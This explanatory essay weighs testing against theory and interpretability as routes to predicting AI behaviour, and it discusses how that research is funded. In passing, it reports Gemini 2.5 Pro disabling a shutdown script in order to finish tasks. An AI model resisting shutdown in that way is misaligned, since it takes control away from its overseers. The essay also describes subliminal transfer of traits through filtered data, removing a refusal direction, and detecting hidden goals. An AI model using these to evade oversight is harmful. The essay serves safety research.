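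AI differs most from boilers in that copies of a model don't fail independently. Marten knew of cases in which two, three or even five neighbouring boilers had exploded together, but a faulty boiler in Leeds did not cause one to burst in Bristol. All copies of an AI model have the same weights, so an input that makes one copy fail will probably make the others fail too, and a company can release a model to millions of people on the same day. But a company can also withdraw a model quickly. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update from everyone within days, whereas owners and inspectors had to find and repair faulty boilers one by one. Fast withdrawal helps only if the damage is reversible and someone notices it in time.

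Boilers also changed slowly. Langlois and colleagues point out that river steamboats had settled on a standard engine by the end of the 1830s, so the lessons of each accident applied to most later boats. Aspirin is still the same molecule that Bayer sold in 1899. An AI developer may replace its main model within months with one that has new abilities and was trained differently, and then has to work out which lessons still apply. Approximate continuity would make that easier, but it is an assumption about future models, whereas an inspector could see that the next boiler was the same kind as the last.

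Current chatbots largely meet the first two of these conditions, that failures are many and bounded. They only partly meet the condition of visibility, and they hardly meet those of independence and slow change. Agents with real power meet fewer still, so their developers need to rely more on something besides experience. But theory was most reliable in these histories when people could check its parts separately. Physicists could have measured the lithium-7 reaction in a laboratory without exploding a bomb, and the Franklin Institute could heat water in a test boiler to see whether it split into gases. The theory behind the heart drugs had passed a check on one of its parts, since the drugs did suppress the extra beats, but nobody had checked whether fewer extra beats led to fewer deaths.

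## Can neural networks be explained well enough to predict them?

Neural networks are in one respect easier to examine than brains or economies, because researchers can record every weight, internal signal and training step. Simon and colleagues, who expect a scientific theory of deep learning, therefore think the obstacle is complexity rather than hidden information. For safety, though, an explanation has to predict something that a fitted trend would miss, and researchers have tested only a few explanations this way.

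### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues call the theory they expect *learning mechanics*, after the branch of physics that studies how forces move objects. In training, the network's full set of weights is the moving object, and the data, architecture and learning rule together supply the force. The theory should start from first principles and make numerical predictions that anyone can check. It should describe averages, as the physics of gases describes pressure rather than single molecules. It should also specify where it stops working, which Newton's theory of gravity did not do.

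One of their examples shows what such an explanation looks like. The *sharpness* of a network's loss is its curvature in the most steeply curved direction. When researchers train a network on the full dataset at every step, the sharpness usually rises for a while and then settles near 2/η, where η is the learning rate. The reason is easiest to see for a loss shaped like a simple bowl, ½sw², where w is a weight and s the sharpness. Each training step changes w to

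(1 − ηs) × w.

If ηs is 1.5, each step multiplies w by −0.5, so w overshoots the bottom but ends up closer to it. If ηs is 2.5, each step multiplies w by −1.5, so w ends up further away. The limit is ηs = 2. A real network's loss isn't an exact bowl, and theorists have shown that overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter regions, which keeps the sharpness near the limit. They have not yet explained why sharpness rises in realistic networks in the first place.

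Learning mechanics has less to offer on scaling laws, where fitted trends have done best. Simon and colleagues admit that nobody can reliably derive the exponents from the data and the architecture. There are several candidate explanations, such as the number of dimensions along which the data really vary, and they regard predicting the exponents beforehand as a decisive test for any of them.

They also reply to people who think the project is hopeless. To the complaint that decades of work have produced no theory, they answer that deep learning's success is recent, that it has supplied many new regularities to explain, and that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. To the complaint that language models are far too complicated, they answer that theories of small parts can be useful long before there is a theory of the whole. To the objection that only a model's high-level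 behaviour matters, they respond by comparing learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology. They accept that their own work is the furthest from psychology, which is a significant concession because safety decisions are mostly about a model's personality and goals.

*Quick Paper Review*, a friendly but unconvinced assessment, makes the related criticism that learning mechanics has mostly explained facts people already knew. It also argues that the theory offers no hope of working out which algorithm a particular network has learned, let alone auditing it. It grants one notable practical exception, a rule for setting the learning rate.

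### A learning rate for a larger network

Training fails if the learning rate is too high and makes little progress if it is too low. Developers would like to find the best rate by trial and error on a small network, which is cheaper to train, and then use it on a large one, but the best rate changes with the size of the network.

The main idea behind the rule is simple. A neuron in the middle of a network adds up signals from the n neurons in the layer before it, each multiplied by a weight. At the start the weights are random, so positive and negative terms largely cancel. The changes made in training do not cancel, because each weight moves in whichever direction pushes the sum the desired way. If every signal has a size of about 1 and a training step moves each weight by about η, as happens with the most popular training methods, the sum moves by about

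η × n.

With a learning rate of 0.001 and a width of 1,000, the sum moves by 1. At a width of 10,000 it moves by 10, which is probably enough to undo much of what the network has learned. Dividing the learning rate by ten solves the problem. More generally, theorists write

η = η₀ × nᶜ,

where η₀ is the number that the developer tunes and c comes from the theory. In this example c is −1. Other layers and other training methods need different exponents.

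The theory also explains which exponents to choose. According to Simon and colleagues, under every scaling that neither blows up nor leaves the network unchanged, a very wide network's internal features either stay as they were at the start or keep changing as it learns. Most tasks require learning features, so developers want the scaling that lets them change, called the *maximal update parameterisation*. In an experiment with language models of several widths, the best learning rate fell as width increased under the standard scaling, but stayed nearly constant under this one.

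So an explanation correctly predicted what would happen in networks larger than any that had been tuned. Its advantage over fitted trends is fairly modest, however. *Quick Paper Review* points out that researchers can also find such rules empirically or with a simple toy model, and reports that, judging by conversations with engineers, academic theory of this kind has not been useful in practice for large language models. The mathematics also describes infinitely wide networks, and theorists can only partly explain why the best learning rate settles down so quickly in networks of ordinary width.

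The rule provides little information about a model's goals or honesty because its derivation doesn't take into account what the training data contain. In the insecure-code experiment, two copies of GPT-4o trained on the same flawed code behaved very differently, yet the same learning rate could have been used for both. The theory predicts how far the weights will move, and a developer could use it equally well to train a larger model efficiently whether that model was honest or deceptive.

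### Subliminal learning

Another piece of theory concerns behaviour more directly. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to that trait. They made a "teacher" model favour a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the animal and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student came to favour the animal too. This matters for safety because developers often train models on other models' output and might expect a filter to remove anything harmful.

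Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about when this should happen. Suppose that the teacher and student start from identical weights, and that a small change Δ to those weights produced the teacher. Let J record how much the model's outputs on some input respond to each weight. On that input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by η × JᵀJΔ. The product of this change with Δ shows whether the student has moved towards the teacher:

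Δ · (η JᵀJΔ) = η × |JΔ|².

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whether the input is a story, a program or a list of numbers. For example, let Δ be (3, 1), J be (1, −1) and η be 0.1. Then JΔ is 2 and the student's weights change by (0.2, −0.2). The second weight moves the wrong way, but the dot product of this change with Δ is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so on the whole the student has moved towards the teacher.

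If the student starts from different weights, the calculation no longer works. The gap between the two models' outputs then also reflects every other difference between them, and the student's J is different too. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialised models, and many people concluded that the effect requires a shared starting point.

The theorem doesn't imply that. It gives a condition under which a student will not move away from its teacher, but doesn't establish what happens when the condition fails. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested the boundary of this condition with small language models that differed in one respect at a time. They looked for students that gave the chosen animal a higher probability than any comparison student whose teacher had no preference for it. The table shows how often this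 happened and the median increase when it did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median increase among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
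| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

Chance would almost never produce this many successes, so the effect crosses the supposed boundary. It is usually much weaker when it does, but one student that shared neither starting weights nor data order with its teacher still gained 61 points. In a second family of models, sharing a training corpus helped slightly more than sharing starting weights.

Larger models show the same drop when the teacher and student have different base models. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), researchers told a Qwen model to love cats and had it write a million number sequences. Another copy of Qwen trained on those numbers then named the cat in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers. A Llama model trained on the same numbers did so in a few per cent, having never done so in 1,000 answers before training. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested whether a skill,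 counting letters, could be passed on in the same hidden way. In the most favourable set-up, a student with the teacher's base model improved from about 27 to 60 per cent accuracy. A student with a different base model scored 9.5 per cent, against 9.3 for its comparison model, although direct training on the task raised its accuracy to 80.9 per cent.

This result supports theory more than the learning-rate rule does. Someone who had only watched traits pass between copies of one model and fitted a trend to the results would have had no reason to expect a different base model to matter. The theorem gave such a reason, and the base model often does matter a great deal. But a developer who treated the theorem as a guarantee and stopped checking student models from other families would sometimes have been wrong.

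Fuller explanations of subliminal learning have done less well so far. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the teacher and student must share a starting point, and that shuffling the numbers removes the signal. But when Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones drawn with the same frequencies, these still passed on 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in one family of models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small add-on to the network. It reports that the effect disappears when all the weights are trained, but Tang and colleagues found that it persisted in a small model trained this way.

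*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) made the most useful forecast. It proposes that the student learns to imitate a fixed pattern in the teacher's internal activity, so a trait should pass to the student only if adding that pattern to a model's activity produces the trait. For preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither happened, and across traits the two effects had a correlation of 0.75. Tang and colleagues found a similar correlation in their small models, but it disappeared once they controlled for how strongly the teacher preferred the animal, which anyone can measure by asking the teacher. In that setting, at least, examining the model's internal activity did not detectably improve predictions beyond what this simple behavioural test provided.

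### The dispute over looking inside

Learning mechanics may never explain why a particular model lies. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to answer such questions, but they disagree about how complete an explanation to seek.

In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team was disappointed by progress toward that goal, including its own. Networks represent more concepts in a layer than the layer has neurons, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. If researchers switch off one part of a network to see what it does, another part may take over, which hides the first part's role.

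Much of the disappointment concerned *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to express the first network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Researchers hope that people can recognise what each feature stands for. The team had expected these features to make better *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity to detect, say, a harmful request. A probe that used only a few understandable features would presumably rely on the right cues and so keep working on unfamiliar inputs. This prediction was mostly wrong.

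That result counts against the view that explanations generalise better than fitted patterns, although it was not quite a direct test. Restricting a probe to a few features doesn't mean that a person has understood them and picked the right ones. Some researchers have chosen features by understanding them, and stopped a classifier from relying on gender by deleting the features they recognised as being about gender, without labelled data that isolated gender. Still, people who knew the technique well made a clear forecast about it and were wrong. The team adds that it learned little from its earlier measure of progress, how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct the network's activity.

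Google DeepMind now recommends *proxy tasks*, which are tests on current models that should track progress towards a goal for future models. One example is finding a goal that other researchers have secretly trained into a model. A proxy task can also test a prediction based on an explanation. If a single internal direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, then removing that direction should make the model comply, and it does. This prediction required only a partial understanding of the model. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best way to suppress the model's recognition of tests came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

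Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behaviour without examining its internals. Nanda's team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which of two instructions took priority. This causal explanation correctly predicted that clear instructions would remove the behaviour. Once the prompt stated that shutdown came first, the model always complied. Relying on written reasoning would be less useful for a model whose written reasoning did not reflect its real reasons.

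Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the goal that Nanda's team gave up. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he compares testing a model's behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and programmers who switch to a proper debugger often discover that several of their assumptions were wrong. He also argues that developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

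Gao's evidence is that explanations have become much simpler. In 2022, researchers traced how a small language model completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom arrived, Tom gave the key to". Their explanation involved over two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, which makes more than 1,500 in all. Gao's team can now explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the team did this by training new models with very few connections, and Gao only guesses that the technique will extend to existing models. He also reports that every current method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures of a good explanation. He reasonably treats this as room for improvement, but it also shows how far the field is from explaining a model good enough to deploy.

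One critic replied to Gao that full understanding is impossible even in principle. The critic argued that even someone with plenty of time, who needed only to answer any one question about a model, would have to deal with all of the model's detail. To be certain of the answer, they would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it. The critic was still happy for the research to continue, and thought it more likely than most research to apply to very different future systems.

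Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, doubts that a compact explanation exists. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) note that a leading model takes up terabytes, while an explanation people can work with is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, which is a compression of at least a billion to one. They argue that if so short a description captured the model's behaviour, it should be possible to build a far smaller model that did the same job. A summary will also leave out the rare and awkward cases, where much of the danger lies. They cite a study of Chinchilla in which researchers spent months finding the components responsible for one task, but those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly.

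The compression argument is a strong objection to a short explanation of everything a model does, but a weaker objection to a short answer to one question. A boiler has many parts, yet "someone has wedged the valve shut" completely explains one danger. "This model pays whenever its internal state indicates that a supervisor is watching" would do the same for a model that makes payments. The point about rare cases is harder to answer, because a summary that is true of almost every payment may leave out a rare payment that drains the account.

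Hendrycks and Hiscott accept some kinds of explanation. They want researchers to study patterns of activity across many neurons, as meteorologists study weather systems rather than molecules, and to strengthen or suppress those patterns. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reply that this would still be a search for mechanisms. A biologist can explain an organ through its cells or a cell through its molecules, and neither account is the one true mechanism. Williams and colleagues suggest judging a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. That standard removes much of the disagreement over whether to study networks at a small or large scale, but the sparse-autoencoder probes still failed by it.

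### Must one run an agent to predict it?

A more radical objection is that there may be no predictive shortcut at any scale. An astronomer can calculate an eclipse centuries ahead without waiting for the planets to move. But some systems seem to be *computationally irreducible*, meaning that no simplified model can predict their future state and the only way to find out what they will do is to let them run.

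*The limited upside of interpretability* argues that advanced AI agents will probably be like this, as ecosystems and brains seem to be. In general, the most efficient way to predict such an agent would be to run it in the exact environment where people will use it. The essay cites the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to build a working model of the brain from its smallest parts, as a warning, and considers it a failure for this reason. The project may have had other problems too. Hundreds of neuroscientists protested at the time that it was premature, and it had sidelined researchers who study thought and behaviour.

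One reply is that people rarely need a detailed forecast. Nobody can predict the moves of AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, without running it, but anyone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will beat them. Similarly, researchers might discover that part of a model checks whether the model is still being tested, and that much of its behaviour depends on the result. They could then predict that its behaviour would change after release without predicting any particular action. The essay accepts that coarse forecasts can be reliable, but expects them to be limited in scope.

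The objection weakens testing at least as much as theory. If an irreducible agent's behaviour can be learned only by running it in the exact environment, then a test in any other environment is a poor guide, and developers cannot safely use the exact environment in an untested regime. The essay recommends relying on simple plans, such as limiting what a system can do. This is sensible, but it avoids the need for a forecast and does not show that tests can provide one.

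Nobody has proved that neural networks are irreducible in the ways that matter for safety. For one simple kind of network, researchers have shown that they can estimate its average behaviour with less computation than running it many times would take.

### Estimating behaviour from the weights

The non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC) has worked since 2022 on estimating what a network does by reasoning from its weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) report ARC's clearest success in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They tried to calculate the average output of plain layered networks with random weights, over random inputs that follow a bell curve.

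A single neuron shows why calculation can beat sampling. Suppose that its input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and that it passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Its average output is exactly

1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399.

Someone who instead tried 100 random inputs and took the average would typically be off by about 0.06, and would need 10,000 inputs to bring that down to 0.006.

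A whole network is harder because the outputs of the first layer no longer follow a bell curve. But each neuron in the next layer adds up many of those outputs, and in a wide network the sum nearly follows a bell curve. The ARC team's algorithm works layer by layer to the output without ever running an input through the network. It uses each layer's averages and the way its neurons vary together to calculate the same quantities for the next layer. For greater accuracy, it also carries forward further numbers called *cumulants*, which measure the remaining departure from a bell curve.

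In networks with 256 neurons per layer and two hidden layers, the best versions of the calculation were around 1,000 times better than sampling for the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, they were 10 to 100 times better. With eight, the most detailed versions started to do worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues also prove, for a related class of networks, that at any fixed depth the calculation beats sampling once the network is wide enough and the required accuracy is high enough. But they measure computation in arithmetic operations, and their present code spends most of its running time on other steps.

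The results on rare events are the most relevant to safety. The team estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. By the rule of three, that many tests without a failure would only rule out failure rates above about one in 1,900. The algorithm estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error of less than 30 per cent. The ARC method derives the probability from the network itself, so it doesn't rely on Jones and colleagues' assumption that a line through the worst test results stays straight when extended.

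These networks are very different from language models. They are random, so they have learned nothing, and the method's guarantees rely on that randomness. Large language models also have many more than eight layers. Wu and colleagues suggest treating a trained network as part structure and part noise, and expect that finding the structure will require a record of its training. When they used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, the method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

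The method also needs a precise description of the inputs and a formula for the failure. Both exist for board games and simulated machines, but there is no formula for "the model deceives its user", and nobody can write down the distribution of requests that a new agent will receive. For untested conditions, a researcher could at best calculate the risk under several guesses about those requests. Testers can't do even that when the dangerous request is too rare to appear in their tests.

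ARC conjectures more broadly that reasoning from a network's parts can always match or beat sampling if researchers also know how training selected those parts. Wu and colleagues call this bold because it would mean that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. The evidence so far comes from untrained networks, but if the conjecture also holds for trained ones, developers could train a model to avoid a disaster that had never occurred in any test.

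## What research does each position call for?

ARC can now estimate the behaviour of small, untrained networks from their weights. A funder might take this as a reason to pay for much more of the same research, which is promising but far from working on the systems it is meant for, or as a reason to pay for tests that developers can use this year.

### A budget for prediction

Someone who puts prediction first would spend most of the money on tests that resemble actual use, and the cost of those tests depends heavily on what the system does. By the rule of three, bounding the failure rate at one in a million uses takes about three million tests without a failure. With invented prices, if each test is a short question that costs a penny to ask and grade, the total is £30,000. If each is an eight-hour task for an agent and costs £20, the total is £60 million, and 10,000 copies working around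 the clock would need 100 days. Bounding the agent's failure rate at one in a thousand would cost only £60,000. A developer can therefore afford strong evidence about a chatbot but may have to accept weaker evidence about an agent and limit the damage it can do.

Registered forecasts of safety properties would take fairly little extra computation. Suppose a developer based the forecast on four smaller versions of a planned model, trained with 1/100, 1/300, 1/1,000 and 1/3,000 of its computation. Training these versions would add about 1.5 per cent to the total. Training each one three times from different random seeds would raise this to 4.4 per cent, and would also show how much the behaviour varies with the seed.

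Staged release takes time rather than money. By the rule of three, the failure rate after n uses without a failure could still be as high as 3/n. If each stage is as large as all previous use, the next one could contain about three failures, and going from 3,000 uses to three million would take ten stages. If each stage is ten times as large as all previous use, three stages are enough, but each could contain about 30 failures. The developer has to decide how many possible failures per stage are tolerable. Incident reporting would make each failure more useful, because companies could add one another's failures to their own tests, much as engineers used Marten's records to learn from other people's boilers.

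Most of this work could start now and would produce results with every new model. After a few releases, researchers would know whether anyone can forecast deception as well as Marin forecasts loss. But these methods can only extrapolate to untested regimes, so the case for funding them also depends on behavior there being roughly continuous with the behavior already tested.

### A budget for explanation

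Someone who puts explanation first would spend money mostly on researchers and computing power, but the largest loss could be the benefits people go without while finished systems are held back for lack of a theory.

Mikhail Belkin, who works on the theory of machine learning, considers a fundamental mathematical theory of deep learning a prerequisite for managing the risks of AI. In the passages quoted in Imbue's *Can we develop theoretical explanations for today’s AI systems?* (2023), he asks researchers to find quantities they can measure precisely and describe their patterns mathematically, as physicists do, rather than prove theorems. He thinks this is feasible because deep learning works on so many kinds of data that its success probably depends on general patterns. Some regularities without a known cause, such as scaling laws, would seem to count as theory in this sense, so an advocate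 of prediction could also fund part of Belkin's programme. Researchers would still not know whether the patterns persist in an untested regime.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for looking inside models in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He described a race between understanding AI systems and making them more capable. He hoped for something like a brain scan that would reveal a model's tendency to lie or seek power, and was willing to bet that researchers would have one within five to ten years. But he also thought that AI systems equivalent to a country of geniuses might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, so by his own estimates the scan could come several years too late. He wanted more researchers to join the field, and he wanted export controls on chips to give democracies a lead, part of which they could use to work on interpretability. Anthropic's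 goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. That target is usefully specific, but Anthropic described its Sonnet 4.5 experiments as far from airtight, which suggests that it had a long way to go in late 2025.

Vanessa Kosoy, an independent researcher, wants a theory that covers far more than today's networks. In a video interview with Will Petillo, she said she is looking for a mathematical definition of an agent that applies to humans as well as machines. Researchers could then define alignment exactly and prove that a particular algorithm is safe, or at least support a conjecture that it is, as cryptographers do. Her main reason is that nobody can reliably extrapolate from experiments without a theory. She compared researchers who fit trends to people who look one step ahead and don't see a cliff three steps away.

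She sees three ways for this work to reach real systems. Theorists might combine it with a future theory of deep learning, or use it to design new algorithms that they understand from the start. Failing that, they could prove things about simple algorithms and reason by analogy about complicated ones. The designers of deep Q-learning, which trains a network by trial and error, reasoned this way from a simpler method that had a mathematical theory. The first two ways need breakthroughs that nobody can schedule. The third could start earlier, but the analogy might fail under new conditions, where people would most want to rely on it.

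Kosoy supports experiments too, but thinks additional money should go to theory because the field has too few theorists. By her account, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has funded her, worked mostly on mathematical foundations until its staff came to believe that too little time was left to finish the theory, and then turned to outreach and policy. Kosoy expected dangerous systems to be several decades away. She said that even a successful policy of delay only provides more time, and that theory is the best use of that time. The two positions are fairly compatible, because an explanation-first programme needs somebody to secure the delay, and one company that waits for a theory cannot make its competitors wait.

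Critics of mathematical foundations say that proofs about the real world either fail or rely on unrealistic assumptions. Their example is resonance, in which small, regular pushes build up into large swings. Early bridge builders could not have proved that their bridges were safe from resonance, because some of them weren't, and a proof that ignored resonance would have been worthless. Defenders reply that resonance appears even in the simplest mathematical model of something that swings. An engineer who proved that a bridge would withstand every force within certain limits of strength and timing would have covered resonance without having thought of it. This is a good reply for bridges, where engineers can measure wind and traffic, but it is less convincing for an AI agent, whose inputs include anything that people might ask it to do.

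### Fundamental or incremental?

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the field has largely given up on fundamental science. He was responding to Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, which had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, though he was more critical of other parts of the field. Nanda's team asks researchers to explain how their work will help and to check it on practical tasks. Ngo objected that this way of thinking steers people away from the most important discoveries. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans that might work within ten years.

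One critic answered that many people sincerely believe incremental work can reduce the risk substantially, and that the vast majority of progress happens that way. Another objected that open-ended curiosity also drove much of the progress in AI, and so helped to create the danger. Ngo replied that early AI researchers had been trying to understand thought, and that with deep learning the field paused this effort to pursue scores that were easier to measure. He admitted that it is easy to construct such a story in hindsight.

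Newton and Darwin show that researchers can develop great theories without a plan, but they are a biased sample, because people remember few of the curious researchers who found nothing. A funder would want to know how often unplanned research succeeds and how long it takes, and neither side offered an estimate.

Nanda's team agrees that some researchers should do basic science, but thinks too much is already done relative to its value because researchers enjoy it. The team recommends checking after about two weeks whether a new direction shows any promise. Kosoy says almost the opposite about where the next researcher should go. Both could be right, because the team was advising people in interpretability, many of whom had spent years on sparse autoencoders, while Kosoy was talking about the mathematics of agents, where very few people work.

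### Where the money goes

Some of the clearest public spending figures come from Britain. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, puts the annual budget of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) at about £66 million, compared with $10 million for its American equivalent. In October the British government announced plans to invest another £120 million in AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. AISI is best known for testing models before their release, but it also does and funds other research, so not all of this money counts as spending on prediction.

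The Alignment Project, UK AISI's main fund for outside researchers, began in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund received more than 800 applications and had grown to £27 million by February 2026. The fund covers research relevant to both positions. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* calls for ways to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, and for ways to design systems that don't try. The first aim may require little theory of why a system would try.

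OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million of the total. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives one reason: if the dominant methods don't scale as expected, outside researchers should already be doing foundational work that doesn't share the same weaknesses. This is a sensible reason to fund theory for a company that relies mostly on experiments, though the sum is tiny compared with what it spends on building models. In February, UK AISI said that the fund's next round would open in the summer, but *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.

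The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another British government funder, has funded a larger programme based on mathematics. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The programme originally aimed to show that powerful AI could do useful work in critical systems under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped that people would then agree to deploy such AI only through a verified "gatekeeper". The original plan included £18 million for a team to develop the necessary machine learning.

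ARIA cancelled that part in November 2025. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He thought ordinary AI development would soon supply many of the abilities the team was supposed to create, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. His successor, Nora Ammann, adds in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The £18 million went to mathematical tools instead, and the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

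ARIA now invites teams to use AI to write critical software, such as the verified firewall that Dalrymple suggested, and to prove that the software has the required security properties. The proof is about the program, so nobody needs to understand the AI system that wrote it. This is a serious use of theory for safety, but it does little to explain neural networks. It helps most where people can use what the AI produces without giving the AI any power.

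The largest recent grant goes to Resolution, a new organisation that wants to understand AI systems. It is led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, and its founders come from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how networks learn. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the grant provides $108 million, with another $52 million if hiring goes well and the work needs the computing power. Resolution would also count an explanation of why alignment is hard as a result. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* calls the grant its largest ever in AI safety. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that the same funder, then named Open Philanthropy, gave only about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024.

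So theory is now better funded than Kosoy's account suggests, at least in one organisation. But these figures can't show the overall balance of funding, because AI companies seldom publish what they spend on testing and interpretability.

### Two machines and 21 coins

In a simple model of the choice between the budgets, somebody tosses a fair coin 21 times, out of sight, and a team has to say whether there were more heads or tails. The team can build one of two machines. The easy machine reports every toss, with a 1 per cent chance of error each time. The perfect machine never makes a mistake, but the team has only a 50 per cent chance of finishing it in time, and will have to guess if it doesn't finish.

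The easy machine gets the majority right about 97 per cent of the time. Nearly all its mistakes occur when the tosses split 11 to 10, which happens in about 34 per cent of cases. A single error can then reverse the result, and the machine names the wrong side in about 9.5 per cent of these close cases, or about 3 per cent of all cases. The perfect machine's chance of giving the right answer is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

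The easy machine is therefore the much better plan, even though the perfect one would be more reliable once built. People who favour incremental safety work use the example to make this point.

It leaves out distribution shift. Suppose that, with probability q, conditions change so much that the easy machine does no better than guessing. Its chance of being right is then

0.966 × (1 − q) + 0.5 × q.

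This falls below 0.75 once q exceeds about 46 per cent, and from there on the perfect machine is the better plan.

In this model, naming the majority stands for deciding correctly whether to release a system. The 1 per cent error stands for ordinary mistakes in testing, and the perfect machine stands for a complete explanatory theory. The chance of finishing the machine is the chance that the theory matures before people need it, and q is the chance that the system enters untested conditions where test results are no guide. The answer depends heavily on the chance of finishing the machine.

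| Chance of finishing the perfect machine | Chance that it gives the right answer (guessing if unfinished) | It is the better plan if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 79% |
| 50% | 75% | 46% |
| 80% | 90% | 14% |

Nobody has measured either probability. Someone who accepts approximate continuity would give q a low value for the next AI model, while Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably put it close to 100 per cent for the first system able to take over. Under the formal model, two people can agree completely about how good the tests are and still prefer different budgets because they disagree about q, though the model doesn't settle which estimate is right.

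The perfect machine also makes theory look better than it is, because a finished theory can be wrong, as the one behind the heart drugs was. If the finished theory has a 20 per cent chance of being no better than a guess, the second plan is right only 70 per cent of the time, and q has to exceed 57 per cent for that plan to be the better choice.

The rule that the team must guess is unfair in the other direction, because a developer without a theory can sometimes wait. Suppose that waiting is worth 0.8 of a right answer. The perfect-machine plan is then worth

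0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9,

and it beats the easy machine once q exceeds 14 per cent. Delay is therefore an essential part of the explanation-first budget. Without it, paying for a theory that may not be ready is a much worse gamble.

A funder who can afford both machines should usually build both. If q is 46 per cent and a team with no machine has to guess, either plan alone is right 75 per cent of the time. With the easy machine as a fallback for the perfect one, the team is right 87.5 per cent of the time. Even if splitting the money cuts the chance of finishing the perfect machine to 30 per cent, the team is still right 82.5 per cent of the time.

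### Theory where tests are weakest

A partial theory could be useful without coming anywhere near the perfect machine. Suppose it only shows when the easy machine has stopped working, so that the team can wait instead of trusting it. If waiting is again worth 0.8, the easy machine with this warning is worth

0.966 × (1 − q) + 0.8 × q.

The perfect machine is now the better plan only if q exceeds 40 per cent, up from 14 per cent. Much of the value of theory may therefore be that developers can use it to work out which test results to distrust.

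This suggests a mixed budget that funds both ordinary testing and theoretical research on the assumptions testing cannot check. In the earlier safety-case example, halving the 1 per cent chance that the model behaves differently in use than in testing would remove 5,000 times as much risk as eliminating the one-in-a-million risk estimated from tests. Funders could look for similarly weak assumptions in each safety case and pay for research on them.

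| Weak point in testing | What a partial theory should explain | How to check it on current models |
|---|---|---|
| The model may recognise a test | Which cues it uses and how they change its behaviour | Predict what it will do when testers remove a cue |
| Different causes give the same test results | Which cause is at work | Predict the results for combinations missing from the tests |
| Retraining may produce a different model | Which solutions training tends to find | Predict how much copies with different random seeds will vary |
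| The failure is too rare to sample | How the network produces it | Estimate its rate, then compare with a very large sample |

The Alignment Project already supports some work of this kind. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. If the method works at a useful scale, developers could more easily predict which solution training will settle on, and perhaps steer training towards solutions they want. Their project is meant to find out whether it does.

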